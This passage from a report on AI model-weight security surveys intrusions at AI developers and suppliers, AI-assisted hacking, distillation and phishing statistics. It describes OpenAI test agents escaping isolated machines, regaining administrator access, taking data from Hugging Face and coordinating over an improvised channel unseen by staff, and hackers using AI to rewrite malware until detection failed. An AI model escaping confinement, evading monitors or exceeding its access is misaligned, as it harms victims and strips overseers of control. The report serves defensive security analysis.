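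A signed build carries cryptographic proof of who or what produced it. If Mastra's users had accepted only versions proven to come from the project's own pipeline, the hand-uploaded ones would have failed the check. Signatures did not help SolarWinds' customers, because the hackers had tampered with the software before the company signed it.

Isolated build machines address that weakness. A vendor can build each release on a fresh machine that nobody can log in to, then build it again elsewhere and compare the results. Customers can also isolate the machines where they install packages. The Mastra attack began with a small downloader that had to fetch the rest of the malware from the hackers' server. It would have achieved little on a machine that could connect only to approved addresses, and the hackers would have had little to steal if the machine held no long-lived credentials.

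Microsoft says that, in addition to Mastra, Sapphire Sleet poisoned Axios, a popular JavaScript component, in April 2026. According to CAIS, an AI safety non-profit, Google linked North Korean hackers to one of the largest attacks in a wave against the AI industry's software infrastructure. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord, 2026) describes another North Korean group that offers developers fake jobs or freelance contracts and sends them project files containing malware.

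Lee and colleagues also record a supplier attack in April 2025, when China-aligned hackers tried to distribute malware through a Taiwanese software company's server. The company serves many Taiwanese manufacturers, but it responded early and prevented large-scale damage.

Hackers can use technology companies to reach other victims. CrowdStrike, a security company, attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored hands-on intrusions in the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to China-linked groups. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) lists access to the victims' customers among the apparent motives, alongside AI capabilities. CrowdStrike inferred these motives, and its percentage covers only the intrusions it observed.

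### Management systems and the machines behind them

An intruder who controls a management system can also control the machines it manages. In September 2025, Google's security analysts described BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese group had installed on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). Ordinary security software usually cannot run on such devices, and the hackers stayed for more than a year on average. The victims included law firms, outsourcing companies and technology firms. From a management server, the hackers could copy a whole virtual machine, such as one that stores passwords, without logging in to it. The equivalent at an AI developer is the control panel in stage four.

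In December 2025 US and Canadian agencies reported that Chinese state hackers using BRICKSTORM malware had entered one organisation's network through a public web server in April 2024 and kept access until at least September 2025, about 17 months. The hackers reached the server that managed the organisation's virtual machines, broke into two domain controllers, which check logins, and exported cryptographic keys from a sign-on server. The attack depended on a path from the web server into the internal network, which stricter access segmentation could have closed. Stolen keys can give hackers access to many more systems. In 2023, for example, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email.

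The Russian group that Anthropic described used stolen credentials for a remote-access appliance to get into a North African government authority, then took over the server that managed its accounts. From there it took more than 300,000 national identity records. The hackers needed no new software flaw, so installing every update would not have stopped them. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins and putting the account server on a separate network would have been more relevant defenses.

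A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's report also used exposed consoles and weak or stolen passwords to enter networks. Once inside, it moved between machines by reusing passwords and exploiting exposed management pages, collecting new credentials as it went. It compromised an education technology company and copied hundreds of megabytes of student data from its cloud storage. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but its connection to the state is unclear. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The operators surveyed government networks abroad, but their hands-on break-ins were all in China.

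### How state-linked operators use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into attempting to break into about 30 organisations worldwide. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to the group with high confidence (Fortune, 2025). *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the group targeted government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had let others use its operation, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities.

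In the Russian campaign described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the operators used AI to identify email and remote-access systems, build lists of targets, register web addresses and send phishing messages. AI agents then watched for successful compromises. Under the operators' direction, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through their networks. It also helped extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

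The stolen data included a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which the group spent several days reverse-engineering. They worked out the product's architecture, components and suppliers, and learned details of an unannounced product. The case suggests that AI can also help thieves understand unfamiliar technology after stealing it, though a checkpoint is a different kind of file.

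The group also used AI to help its malware avoid detection. When a security product recognised one of its programs, AI agents rewrote and retested the program until the product no longer recognised it. This makes defences that depend on recognising known malware less useful. The hackers still had to sign in to accounts, contact unfamiliar machines and copy large amounts of data, and a company can look for all of these without recognising the malware.

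The hackers in these operations used stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched equipment, and Anthropic found no entirely new type of attack. AI made the work faster and let fewer people do more of it. In one criminal case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours. If a state-linked group could move that fast inside an AI developer, an alert left until the next morning would come too late to prevent the early stages, though it might still come in time to stop terabytes of data from leaving.

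Other investigators have seen narrower uses of AI. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* describes how Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used generative AI to improve public code for attacking a website add-on. Groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used Google's Gemini for research, target selection and phishing, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google*.

Anthropic's evidence is unusually detailed because the company could see instructions the hackers gave its model. The evidence is still partial, because an operator can also use another company's model, which Anthropic can't monitor, or an open one, whose developer sees nothing. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. The reports therefore support the claim that AI makes hacking cheaper and faster more strongly than the claim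 that AI systems conduct espionage alone.

### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

A state might not need to steal a model if its companies can distil it by training their own models on its answers. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning. Anthropic says several Chinese companies have found ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning, despite measures meant to conceal it.

The scale is large. Anthropic attributes the following numbers of exchanges, each a request and its response, to five companies:

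| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. If an average exchange ran to 10,000 characters, 190 million would contain about 1.9 terabytes of text, nearly as much data as the two-terabyte checkpoint. All of it would have left through the public service, so an egress cap on the checkpoint storage would not have limited it.

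The NSA, CISA and FBI said in a September 2026 advisory that distillation is the core of the accused companies' AI strategy, and that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. The companies buy access through resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They also use cloud providers and shared subscriptions, and switch automatically to another route when one stops working. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

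The companies have good reasons to prefer this route because it requires no spy inside the developer and no access to its storage, and they can keep whatever they collected before a ban. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported. Both statements could be true if the copies do well on common tests but less well on work that the distillers didn't sample.

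China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Anthropic's figures support the general allegation, but the agencies' account of which models were used to train which Chinese product should be treated with more caution.

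Distillation misses much of what the original model can do, because the new model learns only from the answers the distiller collected. The distiller also needs its own model and the computing power to train it further. A weight thief gets the original model, including abilities that nobody thought to test, and can use it without further training. The thief can also distill the stolen model in private, generating any amount of training data without account limits or monitoring by the developer.

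The difference is greatest for models that the public cannot use. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is generally available. Safeguards can also block access to particular abilities of a public model. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards interfered, and turned to models it considered less protected. Someone who had Fable's weights could try to remove those safeguards with further training.

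Distillation may well be enough for a company that wants a cheaper chatbot or coding assistant. A state that wants a secret model, or the full cyber abilities of a restricted one, still has reason to steal the weights, and better defences against distillation could give it more reason to do so. The three agencies recommend looking for accounts that reach maximum use immediately, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. These measures protect the public service but not stored checkpoints, so a developer has to fund defences against both distillation and theft.

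### What case records miss

Case records cover only intrusions that someone detected. In early 2026 the security company Dream found that China-linked hackers had infected people's devices by sending them false US policy briefings. Its chief executive said there were many victims but did not know who they were or how many, according to Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* (2026).

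The known cases probably also overrepresent careless groups, which leave more traces and are easier to catch. Successful groups may remain hidden, victims may keep break-ins secret, and security companies mostly see their own customers' systems. According to Paganini's February 2026 account of Google's findings, state-linked groups had not breached frontier models. Google knows its own systems well, but it cannot know about every intrusion elsewhere.

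Attribution can fail even when investigators have good technical evidence. They usually compare malware, internet addresses, working methods and targets with earlier campaigns, but groups can share tools or hire the same supplier. Lee and colleagues found that some China-aligned groups also share access to victims, with one group breaking in and letting another use the same route. In some incidents, they saw two groups active in the same session. An AI developer attacked this way might correctly identify one intruder and remove its malware, but leave the other with a working login.

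## Case records of intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers

Most of the break-ins that AI companies and their suppliers have made public were carried out not by states but by security researchers, criminals, contractors, an employee and, in one case, a company's own AI agents. Nobody has reported that any of these intruders took a frontier model's weights. Some reached code, credentials or training data, and in several cases nothing at the company stopped them from going further.

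### From a public forum to OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got from OpenAI's public help forum into the repository that holds the company's internal code. They described the attack that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), under the names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. It had four steps:

1. OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, discussion software that another company hosts. Members can upload pictures. The software passed one picture format to a free image-reading program with a serious flaw, and a specially made picture gave the researchers control of the forum.
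2. Members can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. This is single sign-on, in which one login system serves many websites. Because of a configuration mistake on OpenAI's side, whoever controlled the forum could also take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there, including employees.
3. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can connect to a user's other services. One employee's Codex was connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together.
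4. The researchers used that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the code, which proved they had access. Then they stopped.

The developers of the image program had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not applied the fix, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. The account by rootxharsh and colleagues puts less blame on Discourse. It says the developers never labelled their change as a security fix, so Debian, the operating system underneath the forum, did not include it in the version it distributed. Frequent updates, the usual remedy for an unpatched control panel, would not have been enough in this case, because a company that installed every Debian security update on the day it came out would still have had the flaw.

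The researchers say they needed less than 72 hours, which fits their account that they began examining picture uploads on 23 July and stopped on the afternoon of 25 July. (Deutscher puts the events in June, apparently by mistake.) But they had started investigating AI companies a few months earlier and already understood how OpenAI's services fitted together. According to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026), the AI usage cost under $3,000. This excludes the three specialists' time, which would normally cost far more. On RAND's scale of attackers, the team falls between a lone professional (OC2) and a criminal syndicate (OC3), well below a state-linked group.

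AI made a real difference to the first step. Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing fix and helped the researchers write an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum. The attack failed on OpenAI's forum, which had a standard protection that places data at unpredictable points in memory. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way round the protection. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) objects that the headlines gave Claude too much credit, since people chose the target and OpenAI's login system led them to the code. Trent is right about the remedy, because the researchers would have controlled little more than a discussion site if the login system had kept the forum separate. But if a company relies on an attack being too laborious to complete, the next model may complete it.

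The headline of CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) is misleading, because the researchers took over accounts and did not touch the model. They did reach a valuable repository. Deutscher reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers say they chose their proof to avoid learning anything sensitive. They could also have used the accounts to open connected Slack channels and email.

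The researchers describe no access to checkpoints, fine-tuning data or the training cluster. A two-terabyte checkpoint would not normally be stored in a code repository, but the code could help a thief find one, because it may show where training jobs save checkpoints and which accounts can read them. A thief could also try to secretly change programs that later run with those accounts' permissions, though someone would usually have to approve the change. In the hypothetical intrusion, the researchers had reached the beginning of stage five and had yet to search for credentials and keys.

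The researchers reported the intrusion themselves; OpenAI's defences did not end it. They controlled the forum by about 06:00 UTC on 25 July and filed a report between 08:00 and 10:00. Between 13:30 and 15:30, several hours after that first report, they took over an employee's account and made their proposed change. At 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem. The researchers' timeline includes no alarm at OpenAI before they made contact. The repair was quick, but its speed does not indicate how long an intruder who reported nothing could have stayed.

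The researchers were friendly but only partly authorised. OpenAI paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It said the programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the payment was for the finding on OpenAI's side, not for what they did to Discourse. Such exclusions are common where another company runs the machines, but they leave a gap, because a state-linked group will look at the forum even if the programme excludes it. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a round of AI-assisted testing with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

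Several changes would have blocked this route. Discourse now processes pictures in an isolated environment, so a flaw in an image program should no longer expose the whole forum. OpenAI could give employees separate identities for public websites, or make forum logins useless anywhere else. It could also limit what an AI tool may open on an employee's behalf. Codex was already authorised to use the repository, so the researchers did not have to log in to GitHub as the employee. A hardware security key would probably not have helped much, since the weakness was in the login system and nobody had stolen a password.

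### OpenAI's test agents and the barriers inside its network

The Hacktron researchers worked from outside and stopped as soon as they reached something important. In the same month, OpenAI was testing AI agents inside its research environment. It had meant to confine the agents to isolated machines, but they compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. No foreign hacker was involved, but the episode is the most detailed public record of how well a frontier developer's internal barriers work.

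OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes five kinds of failure. The last column lists the changes OpenAI says it made in response, some of which were still in progress.

| Barrier | How it failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access for test machines | The machines could reach an internal service for software packages, which had internet access | Limited outgoing traffic to approved destinations and closed indirect routes for high-risk work |
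| Separate credentials | Many jobs shared one login to the package service | Removed the shared login |
| Isolation of test machines from their hosts | Agents gained control of underlying machines, once through a publicly known flaw | Required virtual-machine isolation and a second, independent layer of network control |
| Removal of the intruder | Agents regained internet access soon after a repair, and administrator access later | Began rebuilding the whole affected cluster and cut the package service off from the test machines |
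| Response to alarms | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue | Told staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes |

The first failure is the most instructive for weight theft. On 9 July an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service. Blocking a machine's internet access is not enough if the machine can reach another one that is connected. A checkpoint store is similarly linked to other systems, such as backup systems, monitoring tools and the servers that handle customer requests, and the company has to check each of them for a route to the internet.

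The second repair worked little better than the first precaution. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, OpenAI found an unauthorised administrator account on it. Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and built a replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again. On 19 July other agents found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage, and used it to gain administrator access again.

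Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that ran virtual machines. They also obtained login tokens connected with the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys. This corresponds to stage five of the hypothetical intrusion and is further than the Hacktron researchers went. OpenAI does not describe any access to model weights, and it says the incident did not affect customer data. It is unclear from the published account how many barriers stood between this cluster and the stored checkpoints.

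After the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the research model that had driven it into restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with this family of models, but on 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had seen little use. SL2 already requires a company to track every copy of its weights. A forgotten copy is attractive to a thief because few people would notice an unfamiliar account reading it. OpenAI promised further controls on access to weights in its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

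At Hugging Face, the agents first used credentials that users had left exposed in public, then exploited flaws in the platform itself. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after taking over the first server, they had administrator-level control in several clusters. They also took private data, including a 731-megabyte file. That is about 1/14 the size of the ten-gigabyte fine-tuning set in the earlier example, and about 1/2,700 the size of the two-terabyte checkpoint. The files came from collections of test problems, which look much like the tasks developers use in fine-tuning, so a data thief would find both the type and the amount of data useful.

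Hugging Face is also a supplier. Developers download models, datasets and software from it, and OpenAI is a customer. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, says the agents could have changed the platform's private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. A state-linked group with the same access might well have tried to alter them, since one poisoned download could give it access to many companies' systems.

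METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, counted about 1,200 intruding agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages over an improvised channel (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed both the channel and forbidden internet use a month before the alert. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not understand what the channel meant. Each group of staff knew only part of what was happening, and because staff already knew the agents were part of a test, their behaviour was easier to explain away.

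Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. It discovered that the intruders were its own agents only after investigating a new alert on 19 July about unusual use of identities. The alert came six days after the worst of the damage at Hugging Face, but it shows that monitoring logins can catch an intruder who has already passed several other barriers.

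Not all of OpenAI's changes would work against human hackers. The company now runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test favors the system, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident. A foreign hacker would also leave no such reasoning to read, unless he worked through one of OpenAI's own agents. Tighter limits on outgoing connections, sensors on each machine, decoys and detection of unusual data volumes are more relevant, because they respond to an intruder's actions, whether the intruder is a human or an AI.

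These defences disrupt a company's own work. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs while it made repairs, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the research model. A company can order such a stop more easily after a public embarrassment than after a single odd login, which may be the only trace a careful intruder leaves.

The incident is only limited evidence about the security of the weights. OpenAI had deliberately run these tests with reduced safeguards, and the machines had to give the agents usable tools. The company may guard its checkpoint storage much better. A foreign hacker would also have to get in first, but could choose targets, whereas the agents were pursuing their test and showed no sign of seeking weights.

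### Training data at contractors and credentials in code

In another incident in 2026, criminals reached OpenAI through poisoned packages from TanStack, a collection of free components that programmers use to build websites. The poisoning was part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware got onto two OpenAI employees' computers, and the intruders then entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI said the intruders took no other code or information, and it found no sign that anyone had used the credentials.

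The attack also exposed the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack* says OpenAI began replacing them and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. Someone with a stolen certificate could make malware look like a genuine OpenAI program, which would make OpenAI the compromised supplier in an attack on its own customers.

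Judging by OpenAI's account, the damage stayed small because the employees, and therefore the intruders, could open only part of the code, and because OpenAI replaced what had leaked. As in the Hacktron case a few months apart, outsiders got into internal repositories through employees' access, though the two groups were different. The TanStack intruders looked specifically for credentials there and found some. Developers can leave intruders fewer usable credentials by keeping passwords and keys out of code and by making those that remain expire quickly.

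Fine-tuning data is more exposed, because much of it is at outside firms. Mercor, one of the larger ones, hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code in LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models, and Mercor confirmed that it was one of many firms affected. An extortion group claimed to hold terabytes of Mercor's data, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate. Even a total that large may consist mostly of recorded interviews and identity documents. Their theft would seriously harm the workers, but they would be of little use for training a model.

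Meta nevertheless paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Besides finished examples, a contractor's files can include instructions to graders, which describe what a developer counts as a good answer, and lists of current projects, which show which abilities the developer is trying to improve. A rival could use both without access to the model.

The Mercor breach is strong evidence that a widely used software package can give hackers access to a firm that holds developers' training material. It is weaker evidence about how much fine-tuning data they took, and no evidence that they could have moved from Mercor into a developer's network, which would have required an account or connection that worked there. A developer can guard against that move by restricting a contractor's account to a separate area for deliveries, as the SL5 Standard proposes, but this does not protect files that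 are still on the contractor's machines. To protect those, the developer has to limit how much each firm receives, require it to delete finished work, and avoid telling any one firm what the whole collection is for.

In a third type of case, which became public in August 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors misused an access key. They got extra use of the models but no weights, which such a key does not expose. Someone with such a key could still collect answers for distillation, and if the vendor's work requires weaker safeguards than customers get, customers may be unable to obtain the same answers. A developer should therefore limit how many requests a contractor's key can make and check that its use matches the assigned work.

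### Thefts that stayed quiet for more than a year

The hacker who stole design details from OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 did not reach source code, according to *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024). Digital Trends reported that the GPT models' code and user data were stored on systems separate from the forum. Some kind of segmentation therefore protected the code and user data, but not the ideas that researchers had written down on the forum, which was easier to enter.

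OpenAI told its employees and board about the breach in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and the company believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but a state-linked group can look like a lone hacker, and a company that does not report an intrusion to the authorities cannot learn whether they have seen the same intruder in other cases.

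Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to the confidential files he stole. According to the US Justice Department, he began uploading them to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The indictment covered more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training job. During this period, Ding was also involved with technology companies in China. Google discovered most of the uploads around the end of 2023, after he had resigned. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

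As far as the charges show, Ding took no weights. The documents he took would help a state build and run its own large computing clusters. His is also the only case here in which the theft was gradual. He was entitled to read the hundreds of documents he uploaded, and he spread the uploads over a year, so Google did not recognize them as theft at the time. An employee who worked with fine-tuning data every day could steal it the same way, in small parts. A checkpoint would probably be harder to take unnoticed, because it can be 200 times larger, as in the earlier example, and few engineers have any reason to copy one.

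The delays differ a great deal between cases, partly because some of the intruders gave themselves away:

| Case | Time until the company understood | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | About 19 months from the first upload | About 22 months |
| OpenAI's internal forum | At most a few months | About 15 months after staff were told |
| OpenAI's test agents | Nine days from administrator access on the package service to its discovery; 24 days until the link with Hugging Face | 25 days |
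| Hacktron | A few hours, through the researchers' own report | 50 days |

Companies often have good reasons to wait before they publish, as Discourse did when it needed time to distribute its fix. The long silence in 2023 is harder to justify, since other AI developers could have checked their own forums for the same kind of intruder.

### How a patient state-linked group would differ

The Hacktron case makes it difficult to argue that a frontier developer's outer defences would hold off a state. Three people reached OpenAI's internal code using a commercially available AI model and a flaw that had been fixed elsewhere. A state-linked group has more people and can keep trying for years. One success does not show how often such attempts fail, and researchers seldom publish accounts of failed attempts.

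A spy would probably take longer to discover, because he would avoid what exposed the others. The Hacktron researchers filed a report, extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, and OpenAI's agents overloaded the service they were using. The agents had found the unguarded routes between OpenAI's systems without causing the crash, and someone using the same routes for ten connections a day might not have set off the June alert either. This is speculative, because a slower intruder also gives the company more days to notice him. Ding's 19 months are the best available indication of what patience can achieve, but he had a legitimate login from the start.

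The cases provide the least evidence about the last two stages, because none of these intruders is known to have tried to gather a complete checkpoint or send it out. The cases therefore don't show whether the intruders could have taken weights. They are more worrying for fine-tuning data, because the amounts that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face show that an intruder with administrator access can remove files large enough to be useful.

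A state would also gain more from an early, partial success. If a state-linked group had found the Hacktron route first, it could have read the code for names of storage systems, looked for forgotten credentials and left without changing anything. After OpenAI closed the hole in the forum, the group would still have had its notes and perhaps a working key. OpenAI's agents used similar leftovers to regain administrator access two weeks after the first clean-up. After any intrusion, a developer therefore has to replace every credential the intruder could have seen, even those with no sign of misuse.

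## Measurements and trials: phishing, patching delays and exposed control panels

A break-in at one company shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. Data on rates comes from trials in which employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff, from security companies' statistics on break-ins and unpatched machines, and from internet scans for open control panels. This data covers ordinary organisations rather than AI developers specifically. A frontier developer may have better defences, but it also attracts more capable attackers.

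### How often staff click, and how little training helps

UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, sent its employees simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed the results for 19,789 full-time staff, whom the hospital had randomly divided into five groups. Staff in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups immediately got training: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise, or a version of either that explained the warning signs in the email they had just fallen for.

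Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Without a control group, a hospital that sent the vacation email first and the password email last might have wrongly credited its training for the drop in clicks.

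The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the employees who clicked formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether the exercise helped or whether careful people are more likely to finish one. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either. Staff who had taken it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

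After the first month 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once, and after the eighth 56% had. More than half of those who clicked did so only once, so the hospital could not have solved the problem by retraining a few careless employees. An attacker may need only one click. If an attacker writes to 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3% reduces the chance of at least one click to 82%.

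These figures don't transfer directly to an AI developer. The trial counted clicks on a link, and not everyone who clicks goes on to enter a password. The hospital had also set its mail filters to let the fake emails through, whereas OpenAI's filters stopped the messages sent to its employees' work accounts in 2024. But the ten emails weren't tailored to individuals. A group that knows which supplier a manager deals with can be more convincing, and AI makes such research and writing easier. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes attackers using language models to write highly personal messages that build rapport with the target. The comparison between trained and untrained staff is more applicable to an AI developer, because both groups received the same emails under the same conditions.

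It also fits earlier evidence. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a click did not make people more resistant, and may have made some more susceptible. But employees' reports of suspicious emails revealed new campaigns quickly, the extra work for the company was acceptable, and people kept reporting over long periods. Reporting should work best against mass mailings. The known campaigns against AI staff and policy experts had fewer than ten targets each, which leaves few people to report them.

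### Why a stolen password fails against a hardware key

If some employees will always click, it makes sense to ensure that a stolen password is not enough to log in. A hardware security key does this by tying each login to the genuine website:

1. When the manager registers her key with the company's login site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. The private number stays inside the key and the site stores the public one. The pair works only for that site's web address.
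2. Each time she signs in, the site sends her browser a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the key, together with the address of the page she is actually visiting.
4. She touches the key, which uses the private number to sign both.
5. The site checks the signature against the public number. It lets her in only if the challenge is the one it just sent and the address is its own.

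The manager may still type her password into a phishing page, but the page's address is different, so her security key has no key pair for it and signs nothing. Forwarding the real site's challenge to her does not help the attackers, because her browser reports the address of the fake page. The real site won't accept the stolen password without the key. A six-digit code from a phone protects her much less, because she can type it into the fake page, which can pass it to the real site within seconds.

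The protection covers only the login. Afterwards the site gives her browser a session cookie, a temporary pass that saves her from signing in again for every page. Someone who copies the cookie can often use it on another computer until it expires. Malware on her laptop can steal the cookie or act through the browser while she is signed in. Mandiant reports that criminal markets trade in active session cookies, and it recommends cookies that expire quickly and work only on the device that received them.

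Attackers can also persuade people to undo the protection. One criminal group phoned company help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to the second proof of identity. If a help desk registers a new key for a convincing caller, the attacker doesn't need to break the old key's cryptography. In the first half of 2025 another group persuaded people by phone to approve a malicious version of a legitimate business application, which could then read their organisations' data. Like the device codes in the Russian campaign, this method uses the victim's genuine account. Administrators can block it by preventing staff from approving unverified applications.

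Hardware keys are also of limited use for programs that read checkpoints, because a program cannot touch a key. It relies on a stored credential instead, like those on the control panel's server in the hypothetical intrusion.

Suppliers may lack even simpler protection. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines data from almost a hundred contributors, found that only 23% of outside firms with missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts had completely fixed the problem. Weak passwords and excessive permissions lasted longer, and firms took almost eight months to resolve half of those findings. A developer that requires its own staff to use hardware keys therefore can't assume that its labelling firm does the same.

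### Flaws, phone calls and stolen logins

Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Verizon's figures cover more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Both companies found that attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws.

| Way in | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Phishing | 6% by email, 11% by voice | 16% |
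| Invented pretext, often by phone | Not listed separately | 6% |
| Stolen login | 9% | 13% |

The phishing rows are hard to compare because Verizon and Mandiant classify deception differently, but both companies report a shift towards the phone. In simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median success rate was 40% higher through voice calls and text messages than through email, although this is based on only 35 campaigns. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a shorter summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the decline to better automated defences.

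These percentages are shares of successful break-ins, so they don't show how likely an attempt is to succeed, and a method's share can fall just because another method is growing. The categories also hide some phishing. If a criminal buys a password that someone else phished months earlier, the investigator will probably record a stolen login. Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access that a different group had already gained, possibly by phishing. Mandiant can classify only cases in which it found out how the intruder entered, which probably leaves out some of the most careful intruders.

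Most of the victims also faced criminals. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. An extortion group can attack any company with a particular flaw, but a state-linked group that wants one developer's model has to use whatever flaw that developer has. The figures are still a good reason to take the unpatched control panel in stage four seriously, since it belongs to the most common category in both data sets.

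### How fast attackers exploit flaws and companies fix them

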